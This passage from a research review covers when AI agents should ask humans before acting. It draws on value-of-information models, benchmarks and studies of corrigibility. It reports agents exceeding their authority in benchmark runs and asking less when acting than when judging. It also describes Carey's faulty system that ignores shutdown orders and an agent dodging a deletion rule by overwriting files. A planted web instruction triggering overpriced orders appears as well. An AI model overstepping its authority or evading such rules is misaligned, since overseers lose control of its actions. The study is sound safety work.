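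Agreeing with the annotators also didn't require much understanding. After seeing the cases, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule to show that a high score can be misleading. The rule matched the annotators' majority label in 69% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models, but its response changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs.

In the twelve cases designed to omit a fact, all ten models requested information every time. Three models also followed explicit rules about permission with balanced accuracy of at least 97%. They seem to have more trouble working out what an ordinary instruction permits.

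### Asking less when acting than when judging

In another test, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the cases as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could ask the user a question at any point, but nobody showed them the proposed action or mentioned permission. All ten asked less often than when they had judged the same cases. These are five of them:

| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Stopped to ask when acting |
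|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, but it also had the largest drop. A designer who selected an agent by its answers to questions about permission could therefore end up with one that almost never asks.

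The test doesn't show why the rates fell. A model that has to think of its own action may choose a safer one that needs no permission, or it may never consider permission unless someone brings it up. The first explanation probably accounts for only part of the drop, because the models called the tool for the proposed action in 60% to 84% of the runs where Pochampally could compare their calls in detail. Two reviewers judged that at least 94% of a sample of calls to that tool did what the proposed action would have done.

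### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues measured what agents do when a task makes it tempting to exceed their authority. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and software. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. The agent can take those actions but never needs them to finish the task.

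The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). When the researchers repeated 30 tasks three times with every configuration, agents exceeded their authority at least once in 24% of the combinations of task and configuration.

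These figures don't measure how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. The tasks come from known failures, and each contains some pressure to overstep, which probably raises the rate. But the count includes only oversteps listed in advance, so it misses any others.

The tasks use 14 kinds of pressure. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applies. The other nine come from the surroundings, such as an easy shortcut or a colleague without authority who says something is urgent. Two of those nine, a planted command and a forged approval, are malicious.

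In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. The rate may be higher under ordinary pressure because developers have trained models to recognise planted commands, while a vague request looks like normal work. Defences against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Another 91 pairs compared excessive actions that would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data, with ones that would not. Agents exceeded their authority at rates of 17.9% and 20.8% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If agents treated permission mainly as evidence about what the user wants, they would probably hold back much more when an unwanted action would also do damage. A safety test that checks only for damage would also miss many cases, because more than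 a third of the runs in which agents exceeded their authority were on tasks where doing so caused no direct harm.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. After adjusting for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of exceeding authority were 40% lower for agents that asked (95% interval 25% to 52%). Asking may not have caused the difference, because a model may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to notice, and it would be more likely to respect the limit on those tasks anyway.

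The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of asking in time, because agents often asked too late to prevent their first excessive action. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, the first question came after the first excessive action.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It refused every proposal that exceeded the agent's authority, even when the agent bundled it with a legitimate one, whereas a busy person might approve both.

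## What an agent's own estimate of a question's value leaves out

An agent calculates the value of information (VoI) from its own probabilities and utilities, so the estimate leaves out possibilities the agent hasn't thought of, often called unknown unknowns. An agent that never considers whether it needs permission, or whether a particular fact might be true, won't ask about either.

### Why an unimagined possibility counts for nothing

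The argument has three premises:

1. VoI is an expectation under the agent's belief.
2. The belief covers only the states on the agent's list. Any other state in effect has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.
3. Some questions matter only because the answer could reveal a state that is not on the list.

It follows that such a question has a VoI of zero, however much is at stake.

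Suppose an agent is certain that nobody uses a folder. It has not considered that the folder might be under a legal hold, which is a duty to keep documents for a lawsuit. In fact, 1 in 200 folders of this kind are under one:

| | No legal hold (99.5%) | Legal hold (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −50,000 |
| Archive | +5 | +5 |

The agent's estimate uses only the first column. It calculates an expected gain of 10 dollars from deleting the folder, whether or not it asks the legal department first. Asking costs 3 dollars, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. The true expected utility of doing so is about −240 dollars, compared with about 7 dollars for asking first.

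An open question such as "Is there any reason to keep this?" has the same problem, because the agent can't think of a reason and so expects the answer to be no. The agent might still learn of the hold if it asks the owner something else and the owner happens to mention the lawsuit. Questions to well-informed people are therefore often worth more than the agent calculates.

A language model can probably explain what a legal hold is, but the calculation uses only the possibilities someone has listed. The guessing games Dong and colleagues used could not reveal this weakness, because the right answer was always among the listed animals or diseases. Tang and colleagues' planning tasks come closer to revealing it, because the models had to think of the missing facts themselves. But the share of facts the models uncovered doesn't show whether they failed to think of the others or thought them unimportant.

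Prompting the model to list more reasons to keep a folder would help. Once the legal hold is on the list with the right probability, the agent can archive the folder and get 5 dollars instead of losing 240. A free, reliable answer would add only another 5 dollars. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) separates these two gains. In the paper's simplest model, someone who has thought of only one of two states prepares for that one and gets nothing if the other occurs. For every set of options with the same best result in each state, the value of awareness and the value of information add up to the same total, so one falls as the other rises. Awareness is worth most when a single option works well in both states, as archiving does here.

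### Three ways to undervalue the same question

An agent may also have the right possibility on its list but give it too little weight, or fail to count the harm:

| Failure | Agent's probability of a legal hold | Loss the agent counts | VoI of asking about a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Not on the list | – | $0 |
| Too little weight | 1 in a million | $50,000 | $0.05 |
| Missing value | 1 in 200 | $0 | $0 |
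| None | 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $4.98 |

Evidence can correct a probability that is too low. If the folder's name mentions a lawsuit, and such names are 100 times as common among folders under a hold as among other folders, the probability rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. The question is then worth about 5 dollars, so the agent asks. When the stakes are high, the agent can also greatly underestimate the probability and still ask. With 50,000 dollars to lose, it asks whenever its probability is above about 1 in 17,000, which is less than one-eightieth of the true figure.

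Learning more facts doesn't help an agent whose utility function leaves out something the company cares about. For example, the agent can know for certain that a folder is under a legal hold and still delete it, because its utility function counts only storage fees and the cost of rebuilding files. It would have to learn what else the company cares about, but an agent that is certain of its utility function assigns no value to asking about it.

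Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error of this kind can remove an agent's reason to defer. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. A correctly built system learns which from the human's instructions. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, and the system believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human says.

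The risky action is worth −50 in half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the human got 2 in all the remaining cases, the average would be −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system ignores the switch too. If the programmer instead hard-codes the system to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This approach is worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

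In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to wait for the human, but Carey points out that the proof assumes the robot's belief about the human's goals is correct. A system that allowed for errors in its own programming could still have a reason to listen to the human, but Carey doubts that anyone could make a system uncertain about everything that might matter.

### A place on the list for "something else"

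One reply is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", with a small probability. The statistician Leonard Savage defended this in a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. George Barnard objected that a hypothesis has to give probabilities for the data, and that we do not know how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true.

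An agent also has to know how each of its actions would turn out if the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", were true. If every action would turn out equally bad, the catch-all doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the value of every action by the same amount. It can make the agent ask only if the designer assumes that some actions, such as permanent deletion, would turn out worse than others.

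Let ε be the probability of the catch-all, and let D be how much worse deleting would be than archiving if it were true. For an agent that is otherwise sure it should delete the folder, an answer that always revealed the problem would be worth:

VoI = min(εD, 5(1 − ε))

The second amount is a maximum, because an agent that judges deletion too risky will archive the folder and lose only the 5 dollars that deleting it would have saved.

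| Probability of "something else" | D = $100 | D = $10,000 | D = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.01 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $1.00 | $4.95 | $4.95 |

With a query cost of 3 dollars, the designer's choice of ε and D decides whether the agent ever asks.

An agent can estimate ε from past experience, but standard rules for doing so can give very different results. Suppose an agent has deleted 998 folders without any unpleasant surprises. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a surprise on the next deletion at 1 in 1,000. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative that starts with a 50% chance that surprises never happen. After n deletions without one, that chance rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.9% here, and the chance of a surprise on the next deletion is 1 in a million. If D is $10,000,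 εD is $10 under Laplace's rule and 1 cent under Haldane's. Both rules also assume that the agent would have noticed earlier surprises, but people might not miss a deleted document until a court asks for it.

Other sources still require judgment. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), a study of how strongly physicists should believe a theory, bases the probability of unconceived alternatives on experience in similar contexts, but its pessimist still gives them more weight than its optimist does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a new hypothesis H a probability of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length of the shortest program that describes H. This settles the probability in principle, but nobody can calculate K(H) in general, and the formula gives no value for D. For consequences, *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown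 Unknowns* (2025) assumes that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state.

The agent also needs to revise its probabilities when it thinks of a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which makes her wonder whether the test strips are contaminated. If she had started out thinking the two kinds of kitchen equally likely and hadn't considered contamination, she would now be almost certain that the kitchen was careless. If she had also given contaminated strips a 1 in 1,000 chance from the start, she would now think them 86% likely.

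An agent can use the same warning sign without assigning a probability to the catch-all. Even a careless kitchen had only a 0.03% chance of producing five infected dishes, so none of the inspector's original hypotheses explained the results well. When every hypothesis on an agent's list explains the evidence poorly, the agent should ask, even if one is much more probable than the others. This check won't detect a legal hold that leaves no trace in the folder.

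Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. They discuss the philosopher John Earman's objection that repeatedly taking new theories out of a catch-all gives later ones less and less probability. For example, if the catch-all starts at 1% and each discovery takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.001%. They avoid this by using sets of probabilities instead of one number, but an agent then has no single VoI to compare with c. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their method also loses the usual guarantee that beliefs converge on the truth, and offers a revised version that keeps a form of it.

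### Planning for the worst case

An agent can avoid choosing ε by considering the worst case instead of the average, but this doesn't help. Minimax regret over a list of states still leaves out unlisted states. If the agent instead considers everything imaginable, any action, including asking, could end in disaster.

A useful worst-case rule therefore needs some limit on what could happen. Plaut and colleagues get this limit from their assumption about similar cases. Their guarantee holds for every pattern of danger that fits the assumption, and the agent doesn't need a prior belief about any of them. It can avoid deleting the folder without having heard of legal holds, as long as the folder looks different from those it has seen the mentor delete. However, the agent has to ask more often, and it needs a measure of similarity that captures the differences that matter.

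Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the agent's probabilities but make it pessimistic. The agent ranks its models of the world from most to least probable and takes them in order until their total probability exceeds a level β. It then picks the plan whose worst expected result under those models is best. In this simplified example, the results run from 0 to 1:

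| Model of the world | Probability | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the folder | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Somebody uses it | 8% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Any change ends all future reward | 2% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would delete the folder. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only the first model and also deletes the folder. At 0.95 it considers the first two models and archives the folder, because the worst result of archiving is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for deleting. At 0.99 it considers all three, and the worst result of either action is 0, so it hands the decision to a mentor.

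The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent picks a model in which the mentor would delete a folder that nobody needs. The mentor would get 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the agent's 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 20% chance of deferring.

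Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. Nobody has to tell the agent which events to avoid. For any event E in a broad class, the agent's models include one that is identical to the true model until E happens and predicts no reward afterwards. Until E happens, the agent's observations fit both models equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β, the agent's level of pessimism, is high enough, the agent always considers the model in which causing E is worth nothing.

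Let w be the initial probability of the true model, and k the twin's probability as a fraction of it. The chance that the agent respects the precedent throughout its life is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (kw)

If w, the probability of the true model, is 1% and k is 1 in 1,000, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. The designer can lower the required β by letting the mentor act first for a while, which raises w. If w rises to 50%, a β of 0.999975 is enough.

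The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its ask rate falls to zero, but neither result bounds how long this takes. The true model has to be among those the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable for a set of models broad enough to ensure this. The agent is also cautious about anything new, whether or not it is harmful. As with Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, the guarantee no longer covers an event once a mentor has caused it.

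### Asking about decisions that seem certain

A much simpler method is for the agent to ask a human about a random share of its decisions, even when the calculated VoI is zero. If it asks about a share α, it makes on average (1 − α)/α mistakes of a given kind before a question reveals the first one, or 49 mistakes when α is 2%.

Suppose the agent faces T decisions, each undetected mistake costs L, and one audit is enough to correct the whole category. The total cost is roughly cαT + L/α, which is lowest when:

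α = √(L / (cT))

With 100,000 decisions, a loss of 100 dollars per mistake and a cost of 3 dollars per query, the agent should audit about 1.8% of its decisions, for a total cost of about 11,000 dollars. If the unknown problem affects 1 decision in 200, never asking would cost 50,000 dollars. But an agent that audited 2% of deletions would, on average, delete 49 folders under legal hold before an audit caught one, for a loss of about 2.5 million dollars. Random audits therefore suit mistakes that are frequent and inexpensive. They also work only if the reviewer reads the question and can recognise the problem.

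An agent can find its mistakes faster if they have something in common. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats. The classifier learned to tell them apart by colour, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their search method groups confident answers by the features of the cases and the classifier's confidence, then asks about a few cases from each group. It treats the groups as options in a bandit problem and asks more often about groups where it has found errors.

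The tests covered pictures, film reviews and product reviews, and the search had enough queries to check 20% of the confident answers. It outperformed checking cases at random, checking unusual cases and checking the cases with the lowest confidence. In the picture test, the search made more queries about brown dogs and white chihuahuas than about white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

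The method works only if errors cluster and the available features distinguish them. Without such features, no search can be expected to beat random checks. In most of the tests, the researchers created the clusters themselves by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data. They also counted any confidence above 65% as high, so the tests are weaker evidence about agents that are wrong when 99% sure.

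Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents that take a series of actions. In their version of the game Flappy Bird, some pipes are copper and some are steel. The agent loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes, but it can't see what a pipe is made of, so even many safe flights past similar-looking pipes don't prove that the next one is safe.

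A simulated expert gave the agent feedback, and the agent learned to predict where it was likely to make serious mistakes. It then asked for help in those situations. These are the results with an expert who objected only to the worse mistakes:

| How the agent learned when to ask | Score | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Watched the expert, who then said which differences mattered | −373 | 5% |
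| Watched the expert and treated every difference as a mistake | −186 | 23% |
| Acted while the expert corrected it | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections gained 58% of the possible improvement with 14% of the queries. Watching an expert can be misleading because a good expert avoids the situations where the agent would get into trouble. In the other game, Catcher, feedback on randomly chosen situations produced much better predictions than demonstrations or corrections. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider random feedback unrealistic, since people normally comment on a task as it unfolds. Random feedback would be easier to arrange for a storage agent, because a reviewer can look at a random folder without reconstructing a whole game.

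### Rules that don't depend on the agent's estimate

A designer can also require the agent to ask before certain actions, whatever VoI it calculates. A rule such as "ask before any permanent deletion" covers legal holds without naming them, along with any other reason to keep a file that the person answering might know of, even if neither the designer nor the agent has thought of it.

In the legal-hold example, asking about 1,000 deletions costs 3,000 dollars. Five of the folders are likely to be under a hold, with 250,000 dollars at stake, so the rule is better than deleting everything without asking if the replies save just over 1% of that amount. Asking about every renamed draft would mostly waste people's time and make them less attentive. The designer therefore has to choose carefully which categories of action the rule covers, and it is sensible to start with irreversible ones.

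The agent may also find a way around the rule. In another of Carey's examples, the system must shut down when told to, but the faulty system takes a route on which the human never gets the chance to give that order. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly built system shut itself down, so it does nothing useful. A reward that exactly offsets what the system would lose by shutting down works if the route leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if the route leaves it even slightly better off.

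A storage agent could similarly obey a rule against deleting files by overwriting them with blank pages. Carey recommends putting the shutdown rule in a small, separate module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The folder's storage system could refuse to delete or overwrite anything permanently without a person's approval. The agent must then be unable to change that setting and have no reason to want to. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe a system with both properties but doesn't construct one.

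## How often an agent should ask as stakes, human reliability and competence vary

A rule such as "ask before any permanent deletion" requires an agent to ask every time it faces that kind of action. For other decisions, an agent that follows the deferral rule asks whenever its error probability p is above q + c/L. How often it asks therefore depends on the human's error probability q, the query cost c, the stakes L, and how p varies from case to case.

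### A formula for the ask rate

Over many decisions, the ask rate is the share of cases in which p > q + c/L. If p is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum M, this becomes:

Ask rate = 1 − (q + c/L) / M

When q + c/L is larger than M, the agent never asks. Suppose p runs from 0 to 0.4, so the agent is wrong 20% of the time overall. The human is wrong 5% of the time, and a query costs 1 dollar:

| Stakes L | Agent asks when p is above | Ask rate | Average loss, never asking | Average loss, always asking | Average loss, following the rule |
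|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 55% | 0% | $0.40 | $1.10 | $0.40 |
| $10 | 15% | 62.5% | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.22 |
| $100 | 6% | 85% | $20.00 | $6.00 | $5.55 |
| No limit | 5% | 87.5% | – | – | – |

The ask rate rises quickly at low stakes and then levels off. Raising the stakes, L, from $10 to $100 adds 22.5 percentage points, and raising L beyond $100 adds at most another 2.5.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for a system that reads fields from financial documents, and notes that review is never worthwhile when q + c/L reaches 1, however unreliable the system is.

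The next table keeps L at 100 dollars and changes one other factor at a time:

| Change | Agent asks when p is above | Ask rate | Average gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 85% | $14.45 |
| A query costs $10 | 15% | 62.5% | $7.81 |
| The human is wrong 20% of the time | 21% | 47.5% | $4.51 |
| The agent's p is never above 10% | 6% | 40% | $0.80 |

The agent in the last row is wrong only 5% of the time, the same as the human, but it should still ask about two cases in five. Those are the cases where it is less reliable than usual and the human is not. It gains little by asking, and it would lose $6 per decision if it always asked, compared with $5 if it never did.

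A more competent agent's ask rate is also more sensitive to the human's reliability. Each extra percentage point of human error lowers the more competent agent's ask rate by 10 points, compared with 2.5 points for the agent in the first row. If the human is wrong 9% of the time, the more competent agent should never ask.

### What high stakes cannot justify

The ask rate levels off at 87.5% because in one of every eight cases the agent is less likely to be wrong than the human. Suppose p is 3% in such a case. With $100 at stake, acting alone loses an average of $3 and deferring loses $6. With $10,000 at stake, the average losses are $300 and $501. Higher stakes multiply the difference between p and q, so they can never justify handing a decision to a human who is more likely to be wrong.

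High stakes can justify finding a better human reviewer. When 100 dollars is at stake, replacing a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time with one who is wrong 5% of the time is worth about 10 dollars per decision.

A safe fallback limits the value of asking in a different way. In the storage example, deleting a folder saves 10 dollars if nobody uses it, archiving it saves 6 dollars in either case, and there is a 10% chance that somebody uses it. The table varies the cost of rebuilding the files after a wrong deletion:

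| Cost of rebuilding the files | Best action without asking | VoI, owner always right | VoI, owner wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Delete | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| $20 | Delete | $2.60 | $2.48 |
| $30 | Either | $3.60 | $3.46 |
| $500 | Archive | $3.60 | $2.52 |
| $2,000 | Archive | $3.60 | $0 |

If the owner is always right, VoI stops rising once the loss passes 30 dollars. Beyond that point, an agent that can't ask archives the folder, so it loses at most the extra 4 dollars that deletion would have saved. If a query costs more than 3.60 dollars, the agent should never ask, however valuable the files are.

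If the owner is occasionally wrong, the value of information (VoI) rises with the stakes and then falls, because a mistaken "nobody uses it" leads the agent to delete a folder it would otherwise have archived safely. If asking costs 3 dollars, the agent should ask only when rebuilding the files would cost between about 25 and 258 dollars. It should delete the folder without asking if rebuilding would cost less than that, and archive it if rebuilding would cost more.

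An agent that has an easy, reversible option for most of its work should therefore ask much less often than you would expect from the size of the possible damage.

### Why average accuracy doesn't determine the ask rate

Three agents can each be wrong on 20% of cases and still need very different amounts of help. Suppose again that q is 5% and a query costs 1 dollar:

| How the agent's errors are distributed | Ask rate at L = $100 | Average loss | Ask rate at L = $5 | Average loss |
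|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of error in every case | 100% | $6.00 | 0% | $1.00 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 40% | 85% | $5.55 | 37.5% | $0.86 |
| Certain to be wrong in a fifth of cases, and right in the rest | 20% | $1.20 | 20% | $0.25 |

How selectively an agent can ask depends on how well it ranks its own answers by how likely they are to be wrong. An agent that can identify exactly where it fails can ask about only those cases, but one that can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones has to ask about everything or nothing.

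In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time.

They required at least 76% of the final answers to be right. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 81% to leave a margin. They then tested it on the other half, where the 95% lower bound on the share of right answers had to reach 76%.

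On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right about equally often (72.8% and 72.5% of the time). But to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was better at ranking its answers by confidence. It was more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and this measure of ranking were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12).

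A system that ranks its answers better can still need more review to meet a particular reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better, but it needed review of 61.9% of them, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. This can happen because systems tend to reuse a few confidence levels, and a threshold can only fall between two of them. The nearest threshold that worked for Qwen gave an estimated reliability of 87%, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and no threshold met the target unless every answer was reviewed.

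This doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, since Sonnet 5 had higher estimated reliability (86% versus 83%) with less review. Designers comparing systems should still look at several targets, because a small change in the target can move one system's ask rate by tens of percentage points.

### When a less reliable human has to review more

The human's 90% success rate in these tests is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the rate to 80%, the share of answers needing review, averaged across all systems and 31 reliability targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At the 76% target, with the human at 80%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 68.8% of its answers and Sonnet 5 of 41.6%. With a perfect reviewer, the shares were 27.2% and 25.6%.

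A less reliable human gets fewer questions under the ask-rate formula but more reviews under Chatrath and colleagues' approach. The formula minimises the total loss, so the agent stops asking where the human no longer helps enough to reduce that loss. Chatrath and colleagues fix a reliability target, so the system needs more reviews to reach it when each review corrects fewer mistakes.

The agent from the first table shows both effects. If a human reviews the share r of cases in which the agent is most likely to be wrong, the overall error rate is 0.2(1 − r)² + qr. With 100 dollars at stake and a query cost of 1 dollar:

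| Human error probability q | Ask rate that minimises the loss | Lowest ask rate that keeps errors to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 36% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 47.5% | Impossible |

If the human reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, the agent and reviewer together can't get their error rate below 15%. A company that misses its target and then sends the reviewer more cases can therefore make the results worse.

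The assumption of a constant success rate may also be too generous, since the cases an agent is unsure about may be hard for people too. When q varies, the agent should rank cases by (p − q)L instead of p. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ranking answers by risk with ranking them by how much a review could repair. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, the paper's index of repairable error left after review was 0.881 with the risk ranking and 0.716 with the repair ranking. But the repair ranking favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and missed every answer that distorted the scope of a claim. It also left more error than the risk ranking when the paper weighted mistakes by severity, so the ranking should include L.

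### When unreviewed errors spread

The formula treats each decision as separate, but in a long task one mistake can affect many later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a planted instruction on a supplier's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

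In their model, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, so the ask rate is 1 − a. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action (pL in the earlier notation), and β the strength with which errors spread. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h · a · (1 + βa)

Without spreading, β is zero and the cost changes at a constant rate as a rises. The best policy is then to review everything if h is above c and nothing if it is below. With spreading, each unreviewed action makes the others more harmful. Setting the slope of T to zero gives the best share to leave unreviewed, as long as it lies between 0 and 1:

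a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

These are the results for β = 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their examples, with costs as multiples of c:

| Harm per unreviewed action, h/c | Best ask rate without spreading | Best ask rate with spreading | Cost at that rate | Cost of the better of all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
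| 0.8 | 0% | 92% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Above 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The book gives an optimum of a* = 0.78 for an agent whose harm per action is "a third of review cost", but 0.78 corresponds to a ratio of 0.3. A ratio of one third gives a* = 0.67, which means reviewing a third of the actions instead of about a fifth.

Errors that spread therefore make some review worthwhile at stakes where isolated errors would not. But finding the exact ask rate often makes little difference. Its saving over the better of always asking and never asking is largest at a ratio of 0.4, at 15%, and is 3% or less at 0.3 and 0.8.

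Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, but there is evidence that errors spread within a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 74 of them, the agents kept and reused the faulty information or plan. Where they could measure it, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7, and no response fully removed the error.

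These figures can't be used to estimate β because the sample excludes runs in which an agent made a mistake and recovered. They do suggest that an early review is more useful than a late one. The model omits this difference because it treats all actions alike.

### Should an agent ask about everything when the stakes are high?

In this model, the answer is yes whenever h is above c, because reviewers never make mistakes and never tire. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches every harmful action when asked very rarely, but only 20% when asked about everything, with a steady decline in between. If r is the ask rate, the catch rate is 1 − 0.8r, and reviews prevent a share r(1 − 0.8r) of the harm. After subtracting the cost of the reviews, the best ask rate is:

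r* = (1 − c/h) / 1.6

When the expected harm is twice the cost of a review, the best ask rate is 31%. As the stakes grow, the best rate rises toward a limit of 62.5%. Asking at that rate prevents 31% of the harm, while asking every time prevents only 20%. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer had a similar optimum, at 64% to 72%. Both results depend on the assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they are asked more often.

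Even reviewers who never tire have limited time. *Queue & AI* (2026) weighs each extra minute of review by how much longer it makes other work wait for the same person. As reviewers get busier, this added wait grows, and drafts that look safe enough are no longer worth checking. In the ask-rate formula, c therefore depends on the ask rate itself, so an agent that starts asking about everything raises c for each of its questions.

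### How agents' questions compare with the models

Under these models, an agent should ask almost every time when it lacks an essential fact, can't guess it, and can get it from a reliable human. In that case, p is close to 1, q is close to 0 and the whole task is at stake.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks of this kind, half code repairs and half database queries. People wrote three to five gaps into each task. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the task doesn't specify how short a quick stop is. Most gaps appear only once the agent starts work, and it has to resolve every gap to complete the task. A simulated human supplies the missing fact if the agent asks for it, and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

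The benchmark penalises both missed gaps and needless questions. Recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking, precision is the share of its questions that target a gap, and the score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores only 14.5%. These are the results for the database queries, where a model succeeded if at least one of three attempts was right:

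| Model | Success with all facts given | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

All four models asked about far fewer gaps than they should have, and on the code repairs none resolved more than 36%. They were almost equally competent when they had all the facts, but their recall differed by a factor of four, so accuracy is again a poor guide to how an agent will ask.

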